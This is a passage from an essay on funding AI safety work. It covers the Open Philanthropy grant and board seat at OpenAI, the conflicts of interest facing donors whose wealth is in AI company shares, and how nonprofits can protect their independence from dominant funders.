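Allowing for what other donors would have done may reduce the grant's harm more than its benefit, whereas in the dispute over human feedback the same discount applied to both. Other donors could have replaced the $30 million, but their choice of board member might not have cared about safety. So the grant could have done little harm and some good, provided that Karnofsky changed something at OpenAI. Critics answer that an organisation with plenty of other offers wouldn't have needed to give up a seat. Defenders say young organisations routinely give seats to major funders and don't consider it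 much of a sacrifice.

Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Some people close to the decision believe he brought about good changes but say they can't describe them for confidentiality reasons. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", which was the right question. A donor who wants to buy influence should get the recipient's permission at the start to publish the answer.

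A donor should also ask someone without friends at the organisation to assess the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Disclosing such ties lets readers allow for them but doesn't make the people involved more objective.

### Donors with AI wealth

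Much of the new money for AI safety may come from shareholders in AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports Berger's view that donors could give roughly $40 billion a year if they spend a tenth of these assets annually. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would more than double the AI safety giving expected in 2026. Berger says nobody really knows what these donors will do.

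If the money does arrive, the $100,000 will matter less to safety work in a few years than it does now. Coefficient also argues for giving early, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. A donor who wants to support both safety and malaria over his lifetime therefore has some reason to start with safety.

Donors with AI wealth have a conflict of interest. Someone with $1 billion in AI shares would lose $50 million if a new rule cut the shares' value by 5%, and a nonprofit he supports may be campaigning for that rule. Even if he would be glad to see the campaign succeed, the nonprofit's staff can't be sure of that, and they may soften a report without anyone asking.

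Donations funded by AI shares still have advantages. The shares are likely to be worth most when AI is advancing quickly, which is when safety organisations most need funds. Donors who give their shares away also reduce their own financial stake in the AI race.

Funders and nonprofits have handled the conflict in different ways. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and has more than a dozen donors so that none dominates. When Coefficient and its main donors' foundation invest in AI companies, they normally give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they don't profit from the AI policies they fund. Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If the Against Malaria Foundation is the malaria charity on the donor's list, he should check how much it will still need from him.

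LawZero is a nonprofit partly to protect it from market and government pressure. It now depends heavily on two governments, and in July 2026 it announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), a chipmaker that profits when companies train larger models. Refusing such gifts would keep LawZero more independent, but it might leave its researchers unable to test their ideas at scale.

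A recipient can protect itself without refusing the money. Open Philanthropy warned in 2017 that an organisation which gets too much of its income from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. If a nonprofit with a $2 million budget and $500,000 in savings loses a donor who supplies 70% of its income, its savings will cover the gap for about four months. If the donor supplies 25%, the savings will last a year, which is probably long enough to find another.

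The recipient can also ask for several years of funding in advance, take cash instead of shares so that its budget doesn't rise and fall with the value of AI companies, and publish a list of its donors. Before accepting any money, it should get written agreement that the donor has no say over what it publishes. Funders sometimes react to public statements. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the rest of a recommended grant because it objected to what the recipient had said publicly.

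These protections are especially important for an organisation that tests AI models, because its reports are of little use if readers suspect that AI shareholders influenced them. If the nonprofit gets most of its money from AI shareholders, the donor's $100,000 could be worth more to it than another $100,000 from them, even if it has no trouble raising money.
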